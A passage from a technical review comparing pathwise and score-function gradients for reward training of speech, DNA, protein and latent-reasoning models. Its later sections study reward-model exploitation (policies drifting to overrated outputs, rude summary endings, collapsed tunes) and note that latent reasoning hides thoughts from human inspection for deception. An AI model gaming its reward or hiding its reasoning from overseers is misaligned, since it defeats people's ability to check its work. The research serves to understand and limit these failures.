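If Whisper transcribes all eight samples perfectly, each gets $R_{\text{CER}}=1$, and GRPO can learn nothing from the group with this reward alone. The second reward can still separate them. For example, two perfect transcriptions with NLL values of 0.3 and 0.9 get rewards of 0.90 and 0.74. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that $R_{\text{CER}}$ was 1 in most cases.

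| GRPO reward | Chinese | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1.41 | 2.46 | 12.45 | 8.58 |
| Error rate | 1.34 | 2.43 | 10.05 | 6.37 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.98 | 2.36 | 9.36 | 6.59 |
| Both | 1.07 | 2.30 | 9.09 | 6.16 |

On Chinese, training with the same score-function gradient removed 5% of the errors when the reward was based on error rate and 30% when it was based on log-likelihood. Part of DiffRO's lead over GRPO may therefore come from its smoother reward. A fair test would reward both methods with the log-probability from the same token recognizer, but neither group ran such a test.

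Percentage gains from different papers are hard to compare. DiffRO halved the Chinese error rate in its first paper, but that experiment used 10,000 training texts, while Liu, Hu and colleagues used 4,000, and the rewards and baseline measurements were different. Liu, Hu and colleagues also used Whisper to evaluate their results in every language except Chinese, so the gains in the other three could partly be specific to Whisper. But native speakers rated the speech trained with both rewards as more natural in all four languages, with the average English rating rising from 4.22 to 4.43 out of 5. The first DiffRO paper reports no listening test.

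GRPO also improved Llasa-1B, whose speech tokens are not aligned with text. With the log-likelihood reward, the model's Chinese error rate fell from 7.73% to 1.05%. Listeners heard no significant improvement in naturalness, and Liu, Hu and colleagues left explaining this to future work. Neither model needed a token recognizer, because GRPO only needs a score for the audio.

### DRAKES: backpropagating through a diffusion model

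Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, used a reward's gradient to design DNA and proteins. Their policy is a masked diffusion model, which starts with every position masked and fills them in over a series of steps, in any order rather than left to right. At each step, the network takes the whole partly masked sequence as input and sets the rate at which each masked position turns into each possible letter. In a short step of length $\Delta t$, a masked position with rate $q$ for the letter A becomes A with probability $q\,\Delta t$.

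Their method, DRAKES, replaces each of these random choices with a Gumbel-softmax. Every position then holds a mixture of the letters and the mask, which the network takes as input at the next step. The reward model scores the final mixture, and a backward pass carries the gradient through the steps to the network's weights. Wang and colleagues found that stopping the backward pass partway often worked better than continuing to the first step. They accept mixtures as inputs because the network can process any vector, although its outputs for them may not be sensible.

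The objective is again a reward minus a KL penalty, but the penalty now compares rates along the whole path. If the pretrained model has rate $q_0$ for a change and the trained model has rate $q$, that change adds

$$q_0-q+q\log\frac{q}{q_0}$$

to the divergence per unit of time. Doubling a rate from 1 to 2 costs 0.39 nats per unit of time. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a model flexible enough to reach it, the optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$, where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. This is the same reweighting of the starting model that policy gradients aim for in text.

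In the DNA task, the model designed 200-letter enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that raise gene activity. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on measurements of about 700,000 sequences in human cells, using sequences from different chromosomes for each. They used one reward model to train the policy and the other to test it. A separate classifier predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as active enhancers should be. The table also gives the correlation between the frequencies of three-letter strings in the designs and those in the most active natural sequences, and the log-likelihood of the designs under the pretrained model.

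| Method | Predicted activity | Accessible | Three-letter correlation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 | −261 |
| Best guided sampling (TDS) | 4.64 | 45.3% | 0.85 | −257 |
| Training on activity labels | 5.04 | 92.1% | 0.75 | −265 |
| DRAKES without KL | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 | −281 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 | −264 |

Without the KL penalty, predicted activity was higher but every other measure was worse. The second reward model did not detect the problem, although it had trained on different chromosomes. Wang and colleagues point out that different chromosomes have many similar regions, so the two reward models probably share errors.

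The protein task shows the same effect more clearly. The model was given a three-dimensional backbone and generated an amino acid sequence meant to be stable and fold into that shape. Wang and colleagues counted a design as a success if one network predicted that it was stable and another that it folded correctly. The pretrained model succeeded 34.4% of the time, the best sampling method 63.6%, and DRAKES 78.6%. Without the KL penalty, all the designs were predicted to be stable, but only 34.1% were predicted to fold correctly. The runs without the penalty are clear cases of reward exploitation through a pathwise gradient.

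Wang and colleagues ran all of these evaluations on a computer and had not yet made any of the DNA or proteins in a laboratory. Physics-based simulations supported the stability of designs for some backbones.

### SEPO and the missing matched comparison

Wang and colleagues did not compare DRAKES with any policy-gradient method. Zekri and Boullé (2025) introduced one, SEPO, in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*. It adapts PPO and GRPO to discrete diffusion models. A policy gradient requires the log-probability of a sequence, which a left-to-right model provides, but a diffusion model can reach the same sequence by too many paths to sum. SEPO works with ratios between the probabilities of neighbouring sequences, which some diffusion models learn directly, and uses importance sampling to correct for samples drawn from an older policy.

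On the same DNA task, Zekri and Boullé report a predicted activity of 7.64 and an accessibility of 99.9%, both higher than DRAKES achieved. So good results on this task did not require the pathwise gradient, even though the reward model is differentiable and the alphabet has only four letters.

These two scores do not establish which gradient is better. Predicted activity rises when a model moves away from natural DNA, as DRAKES did when trained without its penalty. Accessibility fell to 82.5% in that DRAKES run, so SEPO's higher accessibility suggests that it did not fail in the same way. But a fair comparison would train both methods to the same KL divergence from the pretrained model and then compare activity, accessibility and resemblance to natural enhancers.

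Most reinforcement-learning methods for diffusion models that write text also use policy gradients, according to *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Unlike DRAKES, SEPO can train on rewards that have no derivative.

### What might separate speech and DNA from text

DNA has four letters and proteins have twenty amino acids, so a soft token blends far fewer alternatives than it does in text. Maddison and colleagues' cautious limit on the temperature, $1/(n-1)$, is 0.25 for four letters and a mask, which keeps slopes moderate, compared with about 0.00003 for a vocabulary of 32,000. The number of possible outputs matters less than the number of choices at each position, since 200 letters of DNA allow about 10¹²⁰ sequences, more than the number of possible 24-token texts in Ziegler and colleagues' work.

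None of these experiments varied the size of the vocabulary while keeping the rest fixed, but the speech results suggest that a tiny vocabulary is not essential. The CosyVoice 3 tokenizer rounds a few numbers to whole values and combines them into one token, so eight numbers with three possible values each would give 6,561 tokens. Two tokens that share most of their rounded numbers may represent similar sounds, and a mixture of them may resemble a third, whereas a mixture of two unrelated words does not resemble another word. This possible difference between speech and text is also untested.

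The rewards in speech are dense and clearly specified. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that density helped, but they tested it with a score-function gradient. Density therefore helps explain why speech models respond well to reward training, but not why the pathwise gradient works for them. The evidence for clear specification is weaker. When Gao, Du and Zhang trained the five-speaker model with the broader reward for several attributes, its Japanese error rate was 14.8%, compared with 8.38% for the recognition reward alone. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected because the broader reward was for different things.

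A transcript also determines what a speech model must say, and a backbone constrains a protein. A request for a positive film review leaves the words almost entirely open, which gives a policy more room to raise the score without improving the text. Pathwise gradients can still work without a target like a transcript or backbone. Enhancer design specifies no sequence or structure, yet DRAKES raised the accessibility score, which it had not trained on, from 1.5% to 82.5% even without the KL penalty.

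Non-autoregressive generation could explain why DRAKES can train through the reward's gradient, but it can't explain DiffRO, because CosyVoice's language model generates tokens from left to right. Both methods give the gradient a shorter path than GRADE, which sent it back through up to 64 generated tokens. In DRAKES, the path grows with the number of diffusion steps instead of the number of DNA letters, and Wang and colleagues shortened it further. In DiffRO's formula, the gradient does not pass between tokens.

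One could test the effect of path length within one model by training a speech policy with DiffRO, then training it again with its own samples fed back as inputs and the full derivative included. If the second version failed, the chain between tokens would be a likely cause. The reverse experiment, removing the chain from a text model, is harder to set up for open-ended writing because DiffRO's shortcut relies on an existing sequence that already has the right content.

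## Latent reasoning: models whose intermediate steps are continuous

A reasoning model usually writes out its working as sampled tokens, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In latent reasoning, the model instead carries its working from one step to the next as vectors. This requires no sampling, so gradients can flow back from each thought to the one before it. Backpropagating a reward into the weights also requires gradients to flow from the reward to the answer and from the answer to the thoughts, but in most designs the path is still broken somewhere between the reward and the thoughts.

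### Coconut: backpropagation from a known answer

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Instead of sampling a token and looking up its embedding, Coconut feeds the output of the network's last layer, called the hidden state, straight back in as the next input. After a fixed number of such thoughts, $h_1,\dots,h_n$, the model returns to writing words. Training minimises

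$$-\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x,h_1,\dots,h_n),\qquad h_t=f_\theta(x,h_1,\dots,h_{t-1})$$

where $y^*$ is the correct text from the training data. As in prompt tuning, the data supply the text, so the program never has to draw a token. Backpropagation runs from the text's log-probability through every thought into the weights. The gradient contains the same kind of Jacobian products as a chain of soft tokens, but these experiments used only six thoughts, so the products stay short. Each thought depends on the one before it, so training with $n$ thoughts takes $n+1$ forward passes in sequence.

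Hao and colleagues first trained the model on written-out reasoning. In each later stage, they replaced one more written step with continuous thoughts, starting from the first step. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and ProsQA, a logic task that requires finding a path through a network of statements.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
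| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, filler tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On ProsQA, filler tokens did about as well as continuous thoughts, so the staged training probably accounts for most of the gain. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts scored ten points higher than filler tokens. Coconut generated about 8 tokens and thoughts combined per GSM8K problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning, but it was less accurate.

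Without the staged training, Coconut did no better than a model that answered directly. Even with an exact gradient through the thoughts, Coconut did not learn to reason when trained only on questions and answers.

### Soft thinking and the lack of randomness

*Soft Thinking* (2025) describes a method that needs no training. At each reasoning step, the model's next input is a soft token without Gumbel noise, $h_t=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,e_i$, which is the average of the token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. The paper reports higher accuracy and shorter reasoning on math and coding problems, and suggests that the mixture lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. However, *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models rely mostly on the most probable token in the mixture, and that adding Gumbel noise improved the results.

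Coconut and soft thinking are both deterministic, so the same question always leads to the same thoughts. A policy gradient can still train such a model, because the answer $a$ is random even if the thoughts are not:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,h_1,\dots,h_n)\big]$$

This method combines score-function gradients with backpropagation. It multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the reward, without differentiating the reward, and computes that gradient by backpropagating through the continuous thoughts.

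Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, applied GRPO to a Coconut-style model with 1.5 billion parameters and found no measurable improvement. One possible reason is that all the answers in a group share the same intermediate steps. If those steps lead to a wrong answer, nearly every sample will be wrong, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

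### Gaussian noise on the thoughts

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, made the thoughts random by adding Gaussian noise to each mixture, $\tilde h_t=h_t+\sigma\varepsilon_t$. Each noisy thought then has a probability density, and the log of that density is a constant minus $\lVert\tilde h_t-h_t\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. Leaving out the baseline, the loss for one sample is

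$$-R(a)\Big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid\tilde h)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t\lVert\tilde h_t-h_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

Training moves each noiseless thought $h_t$ towards the noisy one that the model used if the reward is above the baseline, and away from it if the reward is below.

This is like the steering-wheel example, but with a vector instead of an angle. The noise is Gaussian, so a pathwise gradient could pass through it, but Butt and colleagues used the score function. Their estimate multiplies the reward by the scaled noise, $\varepsilon_t/\sigma$. With embeddings of 3,000 numbers, a single reward multiplies 3,000 random numbers at every step, and we can tell which of them helped only by averaging over many samples.

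Training takes little compute. The program records the noisy thoughts and treats them as fixed, so it can compute all their densities in one parallel pass, as it does for ordinary tokens. Butt and colleagues used up to 512 thoughts per answer. They note that backpropagating through the whole chain is possible in principle but causes memory and technical problems.

They trained three Llama and Qwen models on either MATH or GSM8K with RLOO, drawing 32 samples per question and checking the answers with a program. They also tested a "fuzzy" version, in which the mixture is almost a single token's embedding before noise is added. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with all the models reasoning in ordinary tokens. "32 tries" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 samples.

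| Reward training | 3B Llama on MATH, one try | 32 tries | 8B Llama on GSM8K, one try | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 82.0% | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| Ordinary tokens | 49.1% | 78.7% | 20.2% | 45.4% |
| Fuzzy | 48.5% | 81.5% | 44.6% | 83.1% |
| Soft | 44.5% | 82.2% | 44.7% | 83.9% |

Butt and colleagues describe the one-try results of soft and ordinary training as broadly comparable across their experiments. On MATH-500, though, soft training trailed ordinary training by more than four points with both of the three-billion-parameter models they trained on MATH. Soft training did better when models had 32 tries, where ordinary training often made the model worse than before training. The large gap for the 8B model arose because ordinary training made it worse, since soft training barely changed its one-try score.

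The soft-trained models generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time. This suggests that the continuous thoughts helped mainly by providing varied training samples.

### Gumbel noise on the logits

*SofT-GRPO* adds the noise before the mixing step, using the Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.1. Write $g_i=\log p_i+\varepsilon_i$ for the log-probability of candidate token $i$ plus its Gumbel noise. The log-density of these noisy values is

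$$\log q_\theta(g)=\sum_i\Big[-(g_i-\log p_i)-e^{-(g_i-\log p_i)}\Big]$$

The loss replaces the probability of a sampled token in GRPO with this density, and keeps GRPO's clipping and group baseline. The program holds $g$ fixed and differentiates only $\log p_i$, so this is still a score-function gradient, although the paper calls it Gumbel reparameterization.

The slope with respect to $\log p_i$ is $1-e^{-\varepsilon_i}$. In the alarm-clock picture, $e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ is the time until clock $i$ rings divided by that clock's average time, so the slope is positive for every clock that rang earlier than its average. After a good answer, training raises the probabilities of the tokens corresponding to those clocks, while ordinary GRPO raises only the probability of the sampled token.

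Crediting several tokens makes the gradient noisier. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.9 and four others have 0.025 each. The average squared length of the score with respect to the logits is about 7.1 with Gumbel noise and 0.19 with an ordinary sampled token. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft token depends mostly on which candidate has the largest logit after the noise is added, but the estimate also includes random variation from the other four.

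The method still trained successfully. The table gives average scores on five sets of math problems, and a program again checked the answers. The models trained with GRPO reasoned in ordinary tokens, while those trained with SofT-GRPO reasoned in soft tokens.

| Model | GRPO, one try | SofT-GRPO, one try | GRPO, 32 tries | SofT-GRPO, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.3% | 61.4% | 82.4% | 85.2% |
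| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 32.6% | 32.8% | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.7% | 73.7% | 88.1% | 90.2% |

The gain on one try averages 0.13 points, which is too small to matter. The gain on 32 tries averages 2.2 points and appears in all three models, but two of the five test sets have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem adds 3.3 points to either set's score.

The paper also compares its results with those of Butt and colleagues for the three-billion-parameter Llama. SofT-GRPO scored 47.2% on MATH-500, while Butt and colleagues' soft-trained model scored 41.3% when reasoning in soft tokens at test time. That model scored 44.7% with ordinary tokens and greedy decoding, so part of the gap comes from how the model was run.

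SofT-GRPO, which allows at most five candidate tokens at each step, was sensitive to its settings. Training collapsed when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.25, and also without the filter that removes the least probable candidates. The paper attributes this to soft tokens that lie too far from the embeddings the model was trained on.

### Why most methods leave the derivative unused

Making a model's thoughts continuous does not make the reward differentiable when a program computes it by checking a sampled answer. Training therefore has to use a score-function gradient for the answer. Using one for the thoughts as well avoids long products of Jacobians, allows parallel computation, and lets training explore different lines of reasoning, which a deterministic chain cannot do.

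Many methods therefore try to give the thoughts a probability. *SLPO* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that have already learned to reason in hidden states. It runs each step four times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and fits a Gaussian to the four results. The density of the thought under this Gaussian replaces the token probability. The Gaussian is only an approximation, so the update may not follow the true gradient of the expected reward. Average accuracy on three sets of arithmetic problems rose from 22.3% to 25.0% for a one-billion-parameter Coconut model, but only from 54.6% to 55.0% for a stronger model of the same size trained with a method called CODI.

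*LEPO* (2026) and *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) use Gumbel-softmax thoughts, as SofT-GRPO does. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports, however, that a direct adaptation of GRPO is unstable, partly because the added noise produces thoughts unlike any the model has learned to use. The paper's remedies include restricting the noise to one side and ignoring the advantages of invalid samples.

Methods that adjust the thoughts for one question at a time also don't backpropagate through the reward. *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) uses REINFORCE because its reward has no derivative with respect to the thoughts. *GradCuit* (2026) backpropagates the log-probabilities of the generated tokens into the thoughts but treats the reward as a constant. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trains a reward model that scores the thoughts directly. This model could in principle supply a gradient, but the method uses its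 scores only to choose among sampled chains of thoughts, with a KL penalty to limit the effect of the reward model's errors.

### Passing a critic's gradient through continuous steps

A learned critic can bypass the sampled answer by predicting the reward from the thoughts. Özeren and Assenmacher also trained a value head to predict from each thought whether the final answer would be correct, then trained the model to raise that prediction. Training was unstable and accuracy did not improve.

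The value head was a single linear layer, which may explain the failure. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so its gradient with respect to a thought points in the same direction for every question. The model could raise the predicted reward by shifting all its thoughts in that direction without solving anything.

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, succeeded with a different type of model. Their method, CFRL, trains a 105-million-parameter model that generates the embeddings of a whole text together. The model starts from random noise, refines the embeddings over many steps (64 on most tasks), and turns them into tokens only at the end. In simplified form, one step is

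$$z_k=\lambda_k z_{k-1}+\eta_k\,d_\theta(z_{k-1})+\psi_k\varepsilon$$

where $d_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the finished embeddings, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\lambda_k$, $\eta_k$ and $\psi_k$ are fixed numbers.

The critic $V$ estimates the probability that the finished text will pass an automatic check. It is a copy of the trained network with an added output, so it can interpret half-finished embeddings. For each update, the program runs the model to an intermediate step, computes $V(z_k)$, and backpropagates it through that step into the weights. It avoids a long chain of derivatives by not differentiating through earlier steps. The program then completes new texts, checks them, and updates the critic's output layers. Value Gradient Flow instead uses a reward's gradient to change the text and leaves the weights unchanged.

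Han and colleagues compared this with a score-function gradient for the same model and with policy-gradient training of GPT-2, a similarly sized model. Countdown and Game24 are arithmetic puzzles, and the knights-and-knaves task is to work out who is lying.

| Model and training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model, supervised | 42.8% | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% |
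| with score function | 42.6% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 47.4% |
| with critic, one value per text | 47.4% | 64.1% | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| with critic, one value per token | 49.7% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-2, supervised | 45.1% | 0.8% | 92.7% | 28.0% |
| with policy gradient | 60.9% | 0.8% | 92.8% | 46.7% |

They also tested the gradients directly, which Nel did not do for GRADE. Before any reward training, they split a set of Game24 samples into two halves and compared the average gradient of each half. Even with 2,048 samples, the two score-function averages agreed no better than those of an estimator whose true average is zero, while the averages computed with the critic agreed from 256 samples on.

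A gradient can be consistent and still be biased, so Han and colleagues took one step along each average gradient and graded the results with the automatic check. The step along the critic's gradient raised accuracy on new problems by about 4 points. The step along the score-function gradient changed accuracy by no more than about 1 point, as did a step in a random direction. This is good evidence that a pathwise gradient from a learned critic can improve a language model's real reward.

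The policy gradient improved GPT-2 by 15.8 points on Countdown and 18.7 on Game24, more than the critic improved the flow model. The flow model's result is therefore not evidence that pathwise gradients beat policy gradients on ordinary language models. The score function does poorly in the flow model because each sample contains noise in every number of every embedding at every step, and the only feedback on all that noise is a single pass or fail. GPT-2 makes far fewer random choices. Making the steps continuous therefore allowed the pathwise gradient to be used but also made the score-function gradient worse.

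CFRL also depends on keeping the critic up to date. When Han and colleagues stopped updating it on Game24, its predictions approached certainty while actual accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%. The normal run ended at 57.5%. They have not tested the method on larger models, natural-language tasks or reward models trained on human judgments.

The old problem remains for language models that generate by filling in discrete tokens. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model's gradient to guide generation, but notes that reward models are not trained on soft inputs. One of its methods then fine-tunes the model on the guided samples, so the reward's gradient affects the weights only through the training data.

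The table compares how each design handles the parts of the path.

| Design | Between thoughts | Thoughts to answer | Answer to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Backpropagation | Backpropagation, with a known answer | Log-probability, differentiable |
| Coconut with GRPO | Backpropagation | Score function | Program, no derivative |
| Soft Tokens, SofT-GRPO, SLPO | Score function | Score function | Program, no derivative |
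| Özeren and Assenmacher's value head | Backpropagation | Bypassed | Replaced by a learned value |
| CFRL | Backpropagation through one step | Bypassed | Replaced by a learned critic |

### Unreadable reasoning and the training gradient

People can read a written chain of thought and look for mistakes or signs of deception, but they cannot read a list of hidden states. One argument for giving up this readability is that continuous reasoning could be trained without a reward model. Many tasks, such as writing a good joke, have no exact check, so training by reward needs a reward model, which the policy may learn to fool. With continuous reasoning, developers could instead collect good answers and backpropagate from their log-probability, as Coconut does. Each example would also provide a detailed gradient for every thought.

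The main objection is that sampled reasoning can pursue the same goal. Let the reward for a written chain of thought $z$ be the probability it gives to a known good answer $y^*$. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]=p_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

which is the model's total probability of giving that answer. A policy gradient can raise it without a reward model and keep the reasoning in words. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses rewards of this kind, computed from the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens.

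Backpropagation probably needs less computation than score-function gradients to make the same progress. The two methods may produce different models even when they share an objective, and it is not yet known whether backpropagation also needs fewer examples or leads to a model that behaves better on new tasks.

Coconut's results weaken the case for continuous reasoning. The model trained only on good answers, without stages, did no better than one that answered directly. The model trained in stages succeeded, but it needed written reasoning to learn from, which is scarce for tasks like joke writing. The experiments used small GPT-2 models, and better ways of stabilising the gradient might change the result.

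Deciding how long to think is another difficulty, because stopping is a discrete choice. The choice need not block the gradient if there are few possible lengths, because the program can try every length and sum over them. You et al. did this with a model limited to 12 thoughts. They gave the model a probability of stopping after each thought and, before any reinforcement learning, trained it to raise the total probability of stopping at a length that led to a correct answer. Tools are harder to accommodate, because a model that searches the web or runs code has to produce discrete commands partway through its reasoning.

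Latent reasoning is more efficient in some settings. On GSM8K, the best one-billion-parameter latent reasoning model from You and colleagues scored 1.2 points higher than a model trained on written reasoning and took 75% fewer steps. But a model can produce latent thoughts without using their content. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) replaced the thoughts of a chess-playing model with noise or a single fixed vector, and found no evidence that the model relied on their content, before or after reinforcement learning. Training through latent thoughts therefore removed that model's readable reasoning, without evidence that useful latent reasoning replaced it.

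## Does discreteness slow the exploitation of reward models?

Sampling discrete tokens blocks the pathwise gradient, and this could also slow the exploitation of reward models. A policy trained with the reward model's gradient may find the reward model's errors sooner than one trained only on scores for the texts it samples.

To state this precisely, let $\hat r(y)$ be the reward model's score for a text and $r(y)$ the text's real quality on the same scale. Write $\Delta$ for the gain in the average over the reference model. The spurious gain is

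$$S=\Delta\hat r-\Delta r$$

The hypothesis is that score-function training produces less spurious reward gain than pathwise training when both use the same reward model and reach the same KL divergence from the reference model.

How much a method seems to reduce exploitation depends on whether policies are compared at equal distance from the reference model or at equal reward-model score. Suppose two policies are both 4 nats from the reference model. One has gained 2 points of score and 1.5 points of quality, and the other has gained 1 point of score and 0.75 of quality. The second policy has half the spurious gain, but only because it has learned less, since a quarter of the score gain is spurious in both cases. Stopping the first run early might have given the same result. A safeguard against exploitation would give higher quality at the same reward-model score.

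No published experiment appears to have tested either version of the hypothesis on text. The evidence comes from theory, from studies of one gradient at a time, and from image models.

### What the two gradients share

The score-function gradient and an unbiased pathwise gradient both equal the gradient of the expected reward on average, so they can differ in how much they lead the policy to exploit a reward model only because of noise. Gradients from relaxations can also differ because of bias.

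In this example, a policy chooses among three texts and has one adjustable logit for each. The reward model overrates the third text, which has no real value. The last column gives the KL optimum for $\beta=0.1$, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$.

| Text | Starting probability | Score | Quality | Gradient for its logit | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
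| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | −0.0909 | 0.000002 |
| Better | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 0.0890 | 0.004 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.996 |

At the start, the gradient for the better text is 47 times larger than the gradient for the exploit, because each gradient is proportional to the text's probability. Early training therefore mostly improves quality, whichever unbiased estimator is used. The optimum is also the same for each estimator, and a policy trained to that optimum writes the exploit almost every time.

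Noise can still affect training speed. With a score-function gradient, the exploit's logit gets a large push when the policy writes the exploit and almost none otherwise, whereas a pathwise estimate with accurate slopes would give it a small push on every draw. At the starting probability of one in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not including the exploit. A short score-function run can miss a rare exploit by luck, and many exploits are probably far rarer than this one.

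A relaxation can also lead the policy towards soft tokens that score highly but correspond to no text. The score gained this way disappears when the policy generates real tokens. For example, soft prompts optimized for a CLIP score led to worse pictures than token prompts did. Following gradients towards such soft tokens can damage the text, but it does not by itself make the finished text score highly.

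Real tokens that the reward model overrates are a greater danger. Gradients through the scoring model can help find them, as AutoPrompt's gradient search found odd trigger words that worked. But RLPrompt arrived at nonsense prompts using only sampled rewards, so a search can find strange text that scores well without those gradients.

### Training on the policy's own samples

Score-function training uses only texts the policy writes, which may keep the policy near its starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found this effect when comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained one group of models on example answers and the other with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on a reward that recorded only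 success or failure.

At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% in the language models.

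Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. A policy that trains on its own answers shifts probability gradually among answers it already gives, while supervised training can move it towards an arbitrary distribution. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that policy gradients converge to the task solution closest to the starting model.

This explanation doesn't depend on the form of the gradient. GRADE-STE also trained on its policy's own samples, yet it ended 10 to 12 nats from the reference model. In comparisons of supervised training with reinforcement learning, the data mattered more than the algorithm. In the image-classification experiment, supervised training did better than reinforcement learning when its examples came from the accurate distribution nearest to the starting model. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model matched that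 model's balance of accuracy and forgetting.

The experiments also rewarded correct answers instead of using a learned reward model. Among correct answers, the one nearest the starting model is usually a good choice. A flawed reward model can give its highest scores to bad answers far from the starting model, and a policy that stays near the start then gets less reward. The result therefore doesn't show how far a policy will move when moving farther increases the reward.

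### Over-optimized summaries and tunes

Policy gradients can move a policy far enough to exploit a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with a range of KL penalties. People compared the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less although the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

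The paper's samples from a policy 250 nats from its starting model tend to end with the same rude phrase, which the reward model evidently overrated. At that distance, a typical text from the policy is about 10¹⁰⁸ times more likely than it was under the starting model, so nobody could find such texts by sampling from the starting model. PPO reached them gradually, because each update changed which texts the policy sampled next. Learning only from sampled texts therefore sets no fixed limit on how far the policy can move from its starting model.

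Some exploits are also easy to find by sampling. A later reward model from the same project was biased toward long summaries. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Samples from any policy vary in length, so a score-function gradient can reflect this bias from the first batch. Blocking the pathwise gradient therefore offers little protection against such errors.

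In Gwern's folk-tune project, described in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, each PPO run tended to collapse onto a single adversarial tune, often one note or short phrase repeated to the end. Early runs collapsed within about 3,000 iterations, and later ones lasted up to 9,000. Gwern rated the bad tunes, retrained the reward model and started again, but the next run would collapse onto a different tune.

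Gwern had weakened the KL penalty because it seemed to prevent exploration. When he strengthened it again, the policy stayed steady for a long time but still collapsed abruptly. The reward model was small and trained on few ratings, and Gwern did not search systematically for better training settings, so a stronger set-up might have prevented the collapse.

His comments on the alternative come closest to a direct claim about speed. He predicted, but did not test, that gradient ascent on the reward model would also find adversarial tunes, and would find several at once from different starting points. A PPO run took a day or more to find one. He saw the faster search as an advantage, because people could then rate the bad tunes and correct the reward model sooner.

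### The curves of over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality rises and falls as optimization continues. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of texts, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized against the smaller models with PPO or best-of-$N$ sampling and scored the results with the gold model.

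Their formulas use $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves separately for each method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The last three rows of the table follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best of $N$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
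| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$N$ formula to samples of up to 1,000 texts and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. They say that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so real quality fell more slowly under optimization.

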